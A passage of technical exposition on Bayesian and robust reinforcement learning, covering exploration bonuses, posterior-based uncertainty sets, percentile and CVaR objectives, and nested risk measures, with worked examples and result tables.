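where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward. When the agent knows little, the formula gives little weight to its unreliable reward estimate. As data accumulate, $u$ shrinks and the estimate takes over.

They tested the method on the Chain and on the same double loop, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each:

| Method | Chain | Double loop |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
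| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX, which treats unfamiliar actions as having the highest reward | 3,090 | 394 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

Planning without a bonus did poorly on the double loop, which shows how much the mean model misses. Two other bonus methods scored 3,462 and 3,465 on the Chain, so EUBRL has no clear advantage over them there. BEETLE, which approximates the Bayes-adaptive value function before the agent starts to act, had the lowest score on the Chain, 1,754. A method that roughly approximates the right objective can therefore do worse than one that solves a simpler objective well.

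EUBRL and RMAX also scored higher than BAMCP (387.6) on the double loop. This comparison puts BAMCP at a disadvantage because the scores are undiscounted totals, while BAMCP maximised discounted reward and so had less reason to explore.

Ma and Lee also prove that, for a broad class of priors, EUBRL's total loss relative to the best policy for the true model grows at nearly the lowest possible rate. For their basic version, which uses observed frequencies, this holds once the number of steps reaches about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. With five states, two actions and $\gamma=0.98$, that is about 12,500 steps, far more than these tests used. This guarantee differs from Bayes-optimality, which concerns the average return under the prior and applies even to a ten-round game. A confidently wrong prior can break EUBRL's guarantee by making the bonus too small to correct the error.

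### Training a policy that has memory

A policy can also learn to use its history without computing a posterior. During training, a simulator draws a model from the prior and runs the policy in it for many steps. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to increase its reward, and repeats this with new models. Since the policy's input doesn't include which model was drawn, it can do well across all of them only by using its history.

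The simple rule in the ten-round example is a policy of this kind with three memory states: no trial yet, success and failure. It gets about 90% of the Bayes-optimal policy's gain over always playing safe. Duff studied policies with a limited number of memory states, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues think many real problems would need far too many. Recurrent neural networks replace the list of memory states with a vector of numbers that they update after every step.

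*VariBASed* (2026) trains such a network to represent the belief and combines it with planning over many simulated futures. Planning takes more computation than running the current policy, but it produces better training examples. The extra computation is worthwhile if updating the network is the slowest part of training, and the paper argues that it is for long histories.

A trained policy can make decisions quickly because most of the computation happens beforehand. However, more computation is no longer guaranteed to eventually produce the Bayes-optimal policy, since training may settle on a worse one. Changing the prior also requires retraining, while BAMCP can use the new prior at the next decision.

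### Replanning between episodes

The approach that needs the least computation ignores future learning when making a plan and updates the plan later. In the method of Shapiro and colleagues, the agent fixes the posterior at the start of each episode, averages the distribution of the random events over that posterior, and finds the best policy for the averaged distribution. It follows that policy for one episode, updates the posterior with the new data, and plans again.

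They prove that the value functions and policies converge to the true optimum if the model family contains the true distribution. With one observation per episode, the error in value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. In their inventory simulations, the method lost less than posterior sampling and improved as they used more samples to represent the posterior.

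This approach suits inventory control because, in their model, the agent observes demand whatever it orders. It doesn't need to explore, so it loses less by ignoring future learning. By contrast, the machine's owner, planning with a fixed posterior, would sell and then get no more data to correct the plan.

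## Building worst-case sets from a posterior

A planner can also use a posterior only to choose the uncertainty set, and then solve the robust Bellman equation as before. This avoids planning over the enormous belief space of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. It also lets the planner fit the size, position and shape of the set to the data and prior knowledge.

The position of an uncertainty set matters even with one unknown parameter. After the machine's twenty quiet nights, many different intervals hold 95% of the posterior probability for its survival chance $q$. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses such intervals as uncertainty sets, updates them at every step, and describes two common types. An equal-tailed interval cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end, while a highest-density interval keeps the most probable values. Here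 the first runs from 0.839 to 0.999 and the second from 0.867 to 1. The machine's worst-case value is 5.6 with the equal-tailed interval and 6.7 with the highest-density one. The equal-tailed interval is more cautious because half of the 5% it leaves out goes to excluding very durable machines, which pose no risk to the owner.

### A ball around the posterior mean

Petrik and Russell start from a fixed dataset and any Bayesian model that can produce posterior samples. For each state and action, they look for the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean $\bar p_{sa}$ that leaves out the true distribution $p^\star_{sa}$ with probability below $\delta/(SA)$:

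$$\psi_{sa}=\min\Big\{\psi:\ \Pr\big(\|p^\star_{sa}-\bar p_{sa}\|_1>\psi\,\big|\,D\big)<\tfrac{\delta}{SA}\Big\}.$$

No formula gives this radius, so they estimate it from samples:

1. Draw many distributions from the posterior (1,000 per state-action pair in their tests).
2. Compute the L1 distance of each one from the posterior mean.
3. Sort the distances and take the one that only a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples exceed.

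The posterior probability that every ball contains its true distribution is at least $1-\delta$. So for anyone who accepts the prior, the robust return is a lower bound on the true return with probability at least $1-\delta$.

One of their examples has three states and one action. The data contain 3, 2 and 5 moves from the first state to the three possible next states, and the prior adds one imaginary move to each. For 90% confidence overall, the usual concentration inequality gives a radius of 1.05, while the posterior ball has a radius of about 0.62. With the posterior ball, the adversary can move 31% of the probability instead of 52%.

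### Why a credible region guarantees more than necessary

Suppose the third next state in this example is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The posterior mean gives an expected value of 0.46. The concentration-inequality set lets the adversary remove all of the third state's probability, for a worst case of 0, and the posterior ball gives a worst case of 0.15. But under the posterior, there is only about a 3.3% chance that the third state's probability is below 0.22. That is the whole error allowance for this state-action pair, so the planner could safely have used 0.22 as the worst case.

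The posterior ball is too cautious because it protects against errors for every value function at once. Writing $\delta'$ for $\delta/(SA)$, it satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}p^{\top}v\le (p^\star_{sa})^{\top}v\ \text{ for every } v\ \Big|\ D\Big)\ge 1-\delta'.$$

The planner needs this inequality only for $\hat v$, the value function that solves its own robust problem. Since $\hat v$ depends on the data and the prior but not on the unknown $p^\star$, it is a fixed list of numbers once the data are observed, so the planner can bound one weighted sum instead of all possible sums. This is harder for a frequentist planner, because in a frequentist guarantee the data are random, and $\hat v$ varies along with the estimation errors.

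A credible region also gives a valid lower bound for every policy, although the planner will use only one. Petrik and Russell show that $\hat v$ is a valid lower bound for that policy if its robust update is no higher than the true update in every state, even if the set does not contain the true model. Under this condition, the amount by which $\hat v$ exceeds the policy's true value in any state is at most $\gamma$ times the average excess in the next states. The largest excess is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive.

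### Fitting the set to the value function

The difficulty is that $\hat v$ depends on the set, and the best set depends on $\hat v$. Petrik and Russell's second algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with this by alternating between the two. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier version of the work, start it from the posterior mean model:

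1. Solve the MDP for the posterior mean and put its value function on a list.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that gives a safe bound for every value function on the list. The ball can have any centre.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. Check whether the balls are also safe for the new value function. If so, stop. If not, add it to the list and return to step 2.

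For the check in step 4, the planner computes the expected value under each distribution sampled from the posterior and takes the $\delta/(SA)$ quantile of the results. A ball is safe if it contains at least one distribution whose expected value is no higher than this quantile. Finding the smallest safe ball is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

With only one value function on the list, the smallest "ball" is a single distribution. Adding more value functions makes it grow. Suppose the list for the three-state example contains $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$. The bad case for $(0,0,1)$ puts little probability on the third state, and the bad case for $(2,1,0)$ puts a lot there. A ball that reaches both needs a radius of about 0.34, roughly half that of the credible region. The true distribution, $(0.3,0.2,0.5)$, lies outside this smaller ball, but the bounds for both value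 functions are still safe.

The smaller set's guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so a planner who later prefers a different policy has to compute a new bound. The loop may never stop, so Petrik and Russell suggest ending it after a fixed number of rounds and using the credible region wherever the check still fails.

### Tests on simulated data

Petrik and Russell also tested their adapted sets in the earlier simulation of a single decision. The bounds from concentration inequalities and credible regions were never too high, while those from the adapted sets were too high in about 5% of the datasets, the most that the 95% target allows. The simulation drew the true distribution from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so it did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

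They also compared the methods by "regret", here the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return possible in the true model. In the single-decision test, credible regions gave a smaller gap than concentration inequalities, and the adapted sets gave the smallest. The advantage of credible regions was larger in a version based on inventory control, where the prior was informative about demand.

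In RiverSwim, a small test problem in which an agent swims against a current, the prior was uninformative and credible regions were only slightly better than concentration inequalities. The adapted sets did substantially better. In a model of a growing pest population, Russel and Petrik report that the adapted sets gave tighter bounds than credible regions "by almost a factor of 2". This measure of regret depends on both the quality of the policy and the tightness of the forecast, so a smaller value does not necessarily mean a better policy.

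No robust method ever overstated the return in RiverSwim or the population model, both complete MDPs, so even the adapted sets were more cautious there than the 95% target required. Russel and Petrik attribute the extra caution to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

### Updating the set while acting

Petrik and Russell build their sets from a fixed dataset, while Derman and colleagues update theirs as the agent acts. They centre an L1 ball on the new posterior mean at each episode and solve the robust problem again. They keep the radius fixed because optimising it for data that keep changing would take too much computation, so new data move the set but do not shrink it.

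To encourage exploration, they also estimate how uncertain the worst-case values are. For a fixed policy $\pi$, an upper bound $w$ on the posterior variance of these values satisfies the uncertainty robust Bellman equation:

$$w(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\mathbb E[\hat p_{sa}(s')]\,w(s',a').$$

Here $\hat p_{sa}$ is the worst distribution in the current set, and $\nu(s,a)$ is the uncertainty from the current step. The discount factor appears squared because variance is measured in squared units. For a Dirichlet posterior, $\nu$ is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action. Derman and colleagues replace this constant with an adjustable number $\beta^2$.

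The agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sqrt w$ to each action's worst-case value and takes the action with the highest total, so it may try an unfamiliar action even if that action's worst case looks bad. Suppose a safe action has a worst-case value of 0.14 and a risky one has 0, with $\beta=1$ and one step left. If the agent has used the safe action 100 times and the risky one four times, it takes the risky action about 39% of the time. Once it has used both 100 times, this falls to about 16%.

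Derman and colleagues ran this algorithm on the earlier problem, in which the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.14 and risky actions whose success probability changes during the run. On average over ten runs, it did better than an agent that explored in a similar way but ignored the worst case.

For larger problems they used neural networks and kept the uncertainty set fixed, adding only the exploration noise, so their rover and pole-balancing results show only the effect of the noise. At the original 0.5% failure rate, the rover with exploration noise reached the goal, which the ordinary robust agent never did. The rover with noise also reached the goal in some runs at a 20% failure rate, although a direct route from corner to corner would succeed only about 2% of the time. In pole balancing, the agent with noise scored best at the original pole length and at longer ones.

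The variance bound assumes that, under the worst-case model, the agent never returns to the same state within an episode, but the neural-network version violates this assumption. The Dirichlet posterior also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, but the tests deliberately changed them. A posterior that counts all past data equally adapts more slowly to such changes as the data accumulate.

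*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) shrinks the sets during use. The planner keeps a list of plausible threat types for each location and removes types as observations make them unlikely. Its policy can therefore start cautious and become more efficient during the mission.

### Changing the shape of the set

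A ball treats all next states alike, even when some errors do not affect the return. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one decision and three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad outcome has an average probability of about 5% and the expected return is 0.19.

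For 80% confidence, the L1 ball needs a radius of 0.277. Most of that radius covers uncertainty about how the remaining probability divides between the two good outcomes, which doesn't matter because they have the same return. But the adversary can use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely, raising its probability to about 18% and lowering the guaranteed return to 0.025.

In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) replace the ordinary L1 distance with a weighted one, $\sum_i w_i|p_i-\bar p_i|$. A larger $w_i$ gives the adversary less room to change $p_i$. They choose the weights to reduce the set's span, the difference between the highest and lowest expected values the set allows. They prove that the guaranteed return falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most the largest span divided by $1-\gamma$.

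The weights are based on the solution of the MDP for the posterior mean. Let $z_i$ be the reward for moving to next state $i$ plus that state's discounted value, and let $\lambda$ be the median of the $z_i$. The weight $w_i$ is proportional to $|z_i-\lambda|^{1/3}$. Resizing the set then restores the required posterior probability. In the three-outcome example, only the bad outcome gets any weight, and the guaranteed return rises from 0.025 to about 0.135.

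They tested the method on five problems at 95% confidence. The table shows the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return in the posterior mean model, as a fraction of the size of that best return:

| Problem | Ordinary L1 ball | Weighted L1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
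| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The weights reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 on average, but they hardly helped with inventory. With sets based on concentration inequalities, the average factor was only 1.6. Those sets also require the planner to choose the weights using separate data, whereas the planner can use the same data to choose both the shape and the size of a posterior set.

*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) instead builds sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, for general optimisation problems under uncertainty. One type of set limits the divergence from the posterior average model, and another limits the posterior average of the divergences from the individual models. For the same limit, the second type of set is never larger than the first.

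### Replacing the set with a quantile

Lobo and colleagues leave out the set altogether. Their update takes a low quantile of each action's expected value over the posterior:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{s'}\tilde p_{sa}(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde p_{sa}$ is a random draw from the posterior, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the highest number that the quantity in brackets reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the three-outcome example, the bad outcome's probability is below 7.7% with posterior probability 80%, so the update gives a guarantee of 0.153. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17.)

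RSVF uses the same kind of quantile to check its sets. Recomputing the quantile in every sweep removes the need for a list of value functions. It also guarantees convergence, as in robust value iteration, because taking a quantile, like taking a minimum, never increases the largest difference between two value functions. With $N$ posterior samples, each sweep takes about $N$ times as much work as an ordinary sweep. Setting $\alpha=\delta/S$ makes the result a lower bound on the policy's return with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

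This update is equivalent to using a set that depends on the current value function. With plenty of data, a credible region is wider than the quantile method's set in at least one direction, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. At 95% confidence for a single state-action pair, the credible region is at least 1.9 times as wide in that direction with five possible next states, and at least 5.0 times as wide with fifty.

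Lobo and colleagues compared the policies on models drawn from the posterior. The table gives the expected return at the 5th percentile of these models, so it measures how good the policies are and not how tight their guarantees are:

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
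| Weighted credible region, L1 | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Quantile update | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |

The three posterior methods did about equally well in RiverSwim, and the quantile update had a clear advantage in the population problem. A method that gives more weight to average return scored slightly higher on inventory, at 460.6, and did better than the quantile update at the 30th percentile in some problems. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so these results again assume that the posterior is right.

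### The caution that remains

All these methods still treat each state separately. Suppose a policy passes through six states, and independent, normally distributed errors in them affect its return equally. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4, and a 95% lower bound on the return needs a margin of 4.0.

With two actions in each state, the union bound divides the 5% among twelve state-action pairs, so each error needs a margin of 2.64 instead of 1.64. A rectangular adversary makes all six errors as bad as possible at once, so the total margin is 15.8, almost four times as large as necessary. The union bound accounts for a factor of 1.6 of this excess, and rectangularity for a factor of 2.4.

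Behzadian and colleagues call the union bound impractical when there are many states and actions. The bound also increases the number of posterior samples needed. With 50 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, each credible region can have at most a 0.025% chance of missing the true distribution. That is one posterior sample in 4,000, so a planner with only 1,000 samples can do no better than use the most extreme one.

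Rectangularity also discards the posterior's information about how states are linked. Suppose the traveller's posterior puts 2.5% of its probability below $q=0.2$ and 2.5% above $q=0.8$. For 95% confidence, the quantile update allows a 2.5% error on each leg, so it gives each leg a success probability of 0.2 and values the trip at 0.4. But the trip is worth 1 for every $q$. Behzadian and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for non-rectangular sets built without a union bound. Such a set could keep the link between the two legs, but the planner would face the computational problems that rectangularity avoids.

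## Optimising percentiles and tail averages over a posterior

A planner can keep the link between the traveller's two legs without an uncertainty set by considering how low the return of the whole trip might be, rather than how bad each leg might be. Applying the posterior probability directly to a policy's return makes optimisation NP-hard in general, so Behzadian and colleagues use sets as an approximation. In practice, the difficulty depends on which part of the posterior the planner cares about and which parameters are unknown.

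### A percentile and a tail average

The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest return that the planner can promise with posterior probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\big(R(\pi,P)\ge y\,\big|\,D\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\delta$ of the posterior. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula for it, which in the notation here is

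$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(\pi)=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\max\{b-R(\pi,P),\,0\}\,\big|\,D\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose a planner draws ten models from the posterior and computes the return of three policies under each. With $\delta=0.2$, a policy's percentile is its third-lowest return, because eight of its ten returns are at least that high. Its CVaR is the average of its two lowest returns.

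| Policy | Returns, from worst to best | Average | Percentile | CVaR | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1, 2, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 16 | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 5, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8.1 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Safe | 6 in every model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The bold policy has the highest average and the highest percentile, the moderate policy has the highest CVaR, and the safe policy has the highest worst-case return. The percentile does not depend on how low the returns below it are, so the bold policy's percentile would still be 9 if its two lowest returns were −100.

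After twenty quiet nights, the machine's value has a posterior mean of 21.8. It exceeds 6.7 with 95% probability, and its average over the worst 5% of the posterior is 5.5. The probability that the machine is worth more than the 17 offered is 57%, so an owner who uses the percentile criterion sells if they require more than 57% confidence.

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, both measures approach the worst case over all parameter values the posterior allows. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call that limit useless for a Dirichlet posterior, because such a posterior never rules out any transition probabilities.

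### Uncertain rewards with known transitions

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of the percentile problem are easy to solve and others are "highly intractable". The easiest case has known transition probabilities and normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards.

Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. When the transition probabilities are known, the possible values of $x$ satisfy a set of linear equations, and the policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by $x$. If the rewards have posterior mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Theta$, the return is also normally distributed, with mean $x^\top\mu$ and variance $x^\top\Theta x$. The percentile problem becomes

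$$\max_x\;x^\top\mu-z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{x^\top\Theta x},$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.64 for 95% confidence. This is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently. Without the square-root term, the solution is the plug-in policy. The matrix $\Theta$ can link the rewards in different states, so the planner does not need rectangularity.

*Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) uses a test problem to show how the extra term changes a plan. A machine passes through 50 stages of wear, and the planner decides when to repair it. Most repairs have a mean cost of 130 and a variance of 1. Costs are less certain towards the end of the machine's life, when one repair has a mean cost of 130 and a variance of 20, and another has a mean of 100 and a variance of 800.

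A plug-in planner compares only the means, so it chooses the option with a mean cost of 100. But at 99% confidence, the upper bound on that option's cost is 166, compared with 140 for the other. The more predictable option is better when the required confidence is above about 90%. Mannor simulated the discounted costs of the plug-in, worst-case and percentile policies on the full problem. The percentile policy gives the lowest cost bound at its chosen confidence level because the cone program is exact in this case, while the plug-in policy has the lowest average cost.

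### Why a single percentile is hard to optimise

With other reward distributions, the percentile problem is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known. The hard part is choosing which models to ignore. With 100 equally likely models and 95% confidence, the planner may ignore any five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them. For each choice, the planner solves an ordinary worst-case problem over the other 95, which is easy when only the rewards are uncertain.

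A club with $n$ applicants, some of whom are enemies, shows that this choice can be as hard as a known NP-hard problem. One applicant, drawn at random, comes to the door, and the policy either admits or refuses them. The posterior contains two groups of models:

- For each applicant, one model pays $n$ for admitting that person and nothing for any other decision.
- For each pair of enemies, one model pays $n$ for refusing either of them and nothing for any other decision.

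Each applicant comes to the door with probability $1/n$. An applicant's model therefore gives a return of 1 only if the policy always admits that person. A pair's model gives a return of at least 1 only if the probabilities of admitting the two enemies sum to at most one, so the policy cannot always admit both. Suppose each pair's model has as much posterior probability as all the applicants' models together. To maximise the probability of a return of at least 1, the policy must achieve this in every pair's model and, within that limit, always admit as many people as it can. The best achievable probability therefore determines the size of the largest group without enemies, which is NP-hard to find.

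CVaR avoids this problem when the transition probabilities are known. Each model's return is linear in $x$, and the formula for CVaR subtracts only the shortfalls below $b$. The objective is therefore concave, and a standard optimiser can find its maximum. The planner does not have to decide separately which models belong to the tail.

### An approximation for Dirichlet posteriors

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the return is no longer linear in anything the planner controls. For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor instead maximise an approximation of the posterior average return. The approximation is the return in the posterior mean model plus a correction based on the posterior variances and covariances of the transition probabilities.

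For the machine, the correction is $\gamma^2v^3\sigma^2$, where $v=15.5$ is the value in the mean model and $\sigma^2=0.0019$ is the posterior variance of $q$. The corrected estimate is $15.5+6.7=22.2$, close to the exact average of 21.8.

An average can stand in for a percentile because the two converge as data accumulate. By Chebyshev's inequality, a return falls more than $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations below its mean with probability at most $\delta$, and the standard deviation shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the policy's shortfall under the percentile criterion is on the order of $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the number of observations of the least-tried state-action pair. The bound can therefore be too loose to be useful if even one action is rarely tried.

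The approximation also doesn't contain $\delta$, so it gives the same policy for 60% confidence as for 99%. With twenty nights of data, under its policy, the machine's owner would refuse 17, although the 95% percentile is only 6.7. The calculation is still useful with plenty of data, and Mannor considered it practical for about 1,000 states. But the approximation is not concave in the policy, so its maximum can be hard to find.

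### Spreading the weight over many percentiles

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, allow a general posterior and look for objectives that are easier to optimise. They rank the models from worst to best for a given policy and assign a weight to each position in the ranking. Equal weights give the posterior average, all the weight on one position gives the percentile criterion, and equal weights on only the worst fraction $\delta$ give CVaR.

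They proved that an objective can be approximated efficiently if its weights never increase from a worse position to a better one and change smoothly enough. Weights of this kind can approximate CVaR but not the percentile criterion, because the percentile criterion gives no weight to models below its chosen position.

Their main example is the $k$-of-$N$ objective, which draws $N$ models and averages a policy's return over the $k$ worst. With $k=1$ and $N=2$, it gives the bold policy in the table 7.54 and the moderate policy 7.59, so even this mild caution reverses their order. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

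1. Draw $N$ models from the posterior and evaluate the current policy on each.
2. Keep the $k$ models with the lowest returns and choose one of them at random.
3. Change the policy slightly towards actions that would have done better in that model.

This is a game against an adversary who picks the $k$ models, and the policy approaches the best one for the objective as the iterations continue. If only the rewards are uncertain, the computation grows polynomially with the number of steps in the decision problem. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best policy may depend on the whole history, and the bound on computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. For five states, two actions and ten steps, the bound includes about 50 billion histories.

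### Weighing the mean against the tail

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so it does not distinguish between policies with the same bad cases and very different averages. The soft-robust objective of Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik includes both:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[R(\pi,P)\mid D\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(\pi).$$

In the table, the bold policy scores $10-8.5\lambda$ and the moderate policy $8.1-1.6\lambda$. The moderate policy is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.28.

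The same objective describes an adversary who can change the models' probabilities within limits. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=0.2$, the adversary can multiply each probability by anything from 0.5 to 3, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. The adversary then gives the two worst of the ten models 30% each and the other eight 5% each, which gives the bold policy 5.75.

When $\lambda=0$, the soft-robust objective is the posterior average over several models. Maximising this average with memoryless policies is NP-hard, so the soft-robust problem is NP-hard too. The best memoryless policy for the soft-robust problem may need to be randomised, and a history-dependent policy can do better still. For small problems, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik find the best deterministic policy with an integer program. For larger ones, they approximate the objective with a robust MDP.

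They also prove that with $\lambda=0$ the planner's forecast is right on average if the true model comes from the prior. For any dataset, the forecast equals the posterior average of the chosen policy's return, so choosing the policy with the highest forecast adds no bias. With $\lambda>0$, the forecast is either correct or too low on average. In a simulation with five states, three actions and 100 observations, plug-in forecasts were consistently too high. Planning with the posterior mean model reduced this error slightly, and averaging the return over the posterior eliminated it.

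### Applying the risk measure at every step

A planner who judges a whole plan by its bad cases may not want to follow it later. In the ten-round example, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.9, each equally likely at first. Suppose instead that the agent has only two rounds, must take the risky action in the first, and uses CVaR with $\delta=0.5$.

At the start, the worst half of the posterior is the model with $p=0.2$. In that model, playing safe in the second round whatever the first result earns $0.2+0.5=0.7$. Taking the risky action again after a success earns $0.2\times1.2+0.8\times0.5=0.64$. The best plan is therefore to play safe in the second round.

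But after a success, $p=0.9$ has a posterior probability of 82%. The risky action's average reward over the worst half of the new posterior is 0.65, so the agent now prefers it to the safe reward of 0.5. Criteria that never cause such a change of mind are called time-consistent.

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, obtain time consistency by applying the risk measure again at each step. They write the method in terms of costs. For rewards over a fixed number of steps, the Bellman equation is

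$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{\delta,\,P\sim b}\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',b')\big)\Big].$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, and $b'$ is the belief after the move to $s'$. When $\delta=1$, the tail is the whole posterior and the equation is that of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the two-round game, the agent plans from the start to repeat the risky action after a success, because it evaluates that decision with the belief it will have after that success.

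The planner still has to work with beliefs, so the equation is no easier to solve than the one for the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The number of functions needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Lin and colleagues derive an approximation that keeps one function per action and demonstrate it on a betting problem and inventory control.

### Risk in the total return

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) instead apply CVaR once, to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. This return is the reward the agent actually collects, so it can be low because the model is bad or because the agent has bad luck in a good one. Their algorithm combines tree search with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next.

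Suppose the traveller's $q$ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and $\delta=0.25$. The expected return is 1 for both values, so its CVaR over the posterior is also 1.

The nested method works backwards from the second leg, which succeeds with probability $1-q$. If the first leg succeeded, $q=0.8$ has an 80% probability and makes up the whole worst quarter, so the second leg is valued at 0.2. If the first leg failed, $q=0.8$ has only a 20% probability, and the worst quarter averages 0.32. Before the trip, the worst quarter consists entirely of $q=0.2$, which gives a value of $0.2\times1.2+0.8\times0.32\approx0.50$.

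To apply CVaR to the total return, the planner needs the distribution of successes. For either value of $q$, the traveller has no successes with probability 16%, one with 68% and two with 16%. The worst quarter of outcomes therefore averages $(0.16\times0+0.09\times1)/0.25=0.36$ successes.

| CVaR applied to | Value of the trip | Choice if home is worth 0.7 | Choice if home is worth 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
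| Expected return in each model | 1 | Trip | Trip |
| Each step, with updated beliefs | 0.50 | Home | Trip |
| Total return, including luck | 0.36 | Home | Home |

Like a rectangular set, the nested method is cautious here because it assumes a low $q$ for the first leg and gives extra weight to a high one for the second. Lin and colleagues argue that a single risk measure on the total always gives a higher cost than the nested one, but the trip is a counterexample.

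But the nested method is sometimes the less cautious of the two. If the agent takes the risky action in both rounds of the two-round game, the expected total in the worst half of the posterior is 0.40, while the nested value is 0.49. The nested value is higher because it accounts for how a lucky success in the bad model would make the agent more optimistic about the second round.

Whether to count luck depends on how often the policy will run. The mail-order firm, with more than a million customers, can ignore it. A patient who will have a treatment once may care about a bad outcome whatever its cause.

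*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) applies two risk measures at each step, an inner one to the randomness within a model and an outer one to the posterior over models. In the paper's example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. If that average is 8,000 in half of the possible distributions and 12,000 in the other half, an outer measure that uses only the worst half gives 8,000. Pooling all the distributions before taking the poorest 5% would mix people from different possible populations.

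Their algorithm alternates between posterior updates and value iteration, and they prove that it converges to a nearly optimal policy for the environment that supplies the data. They test it in two small experiments and on hedging financial options.

### Learning while being cautious

The nested method becomes simpler if the planner updates the posterior only between episodes, because the belief then drops out of the state. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how cautious this version is when there are plenty of data. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the value of the next state and $n_s$ the number of observations of the policy's action in state $s$. On average, each step lowers the value by about

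$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}\cdot\frac{\phi(z_{1-\delta})}{\delta},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The last factor is 0.80 for the worst half of the posterior, 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. With 100 times as much data, the reduction is a tenth as large, and the planner does not have to adjust any setting. But the reductions add up over future steps. If they are the same in every state and $\gamma=0.98$, the total is 50 times the reduction for one step.

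Their agent learns while acting. In each episode it draws several models from the posterior and plans with the CVaR estimated from them. Their analysis uses about $1/\delta$ models. With $\delta=0.05$, the agent draws twenty models and uses the lowest of the twenty estimates for each action. With $\delta=1$, it draws one model, which is ordinary posterior sampling. The agent explores because its draws are random. A smaller $\delta$ makes it more cautious, but the larger sample also makes its estimates less random, so it explores less.

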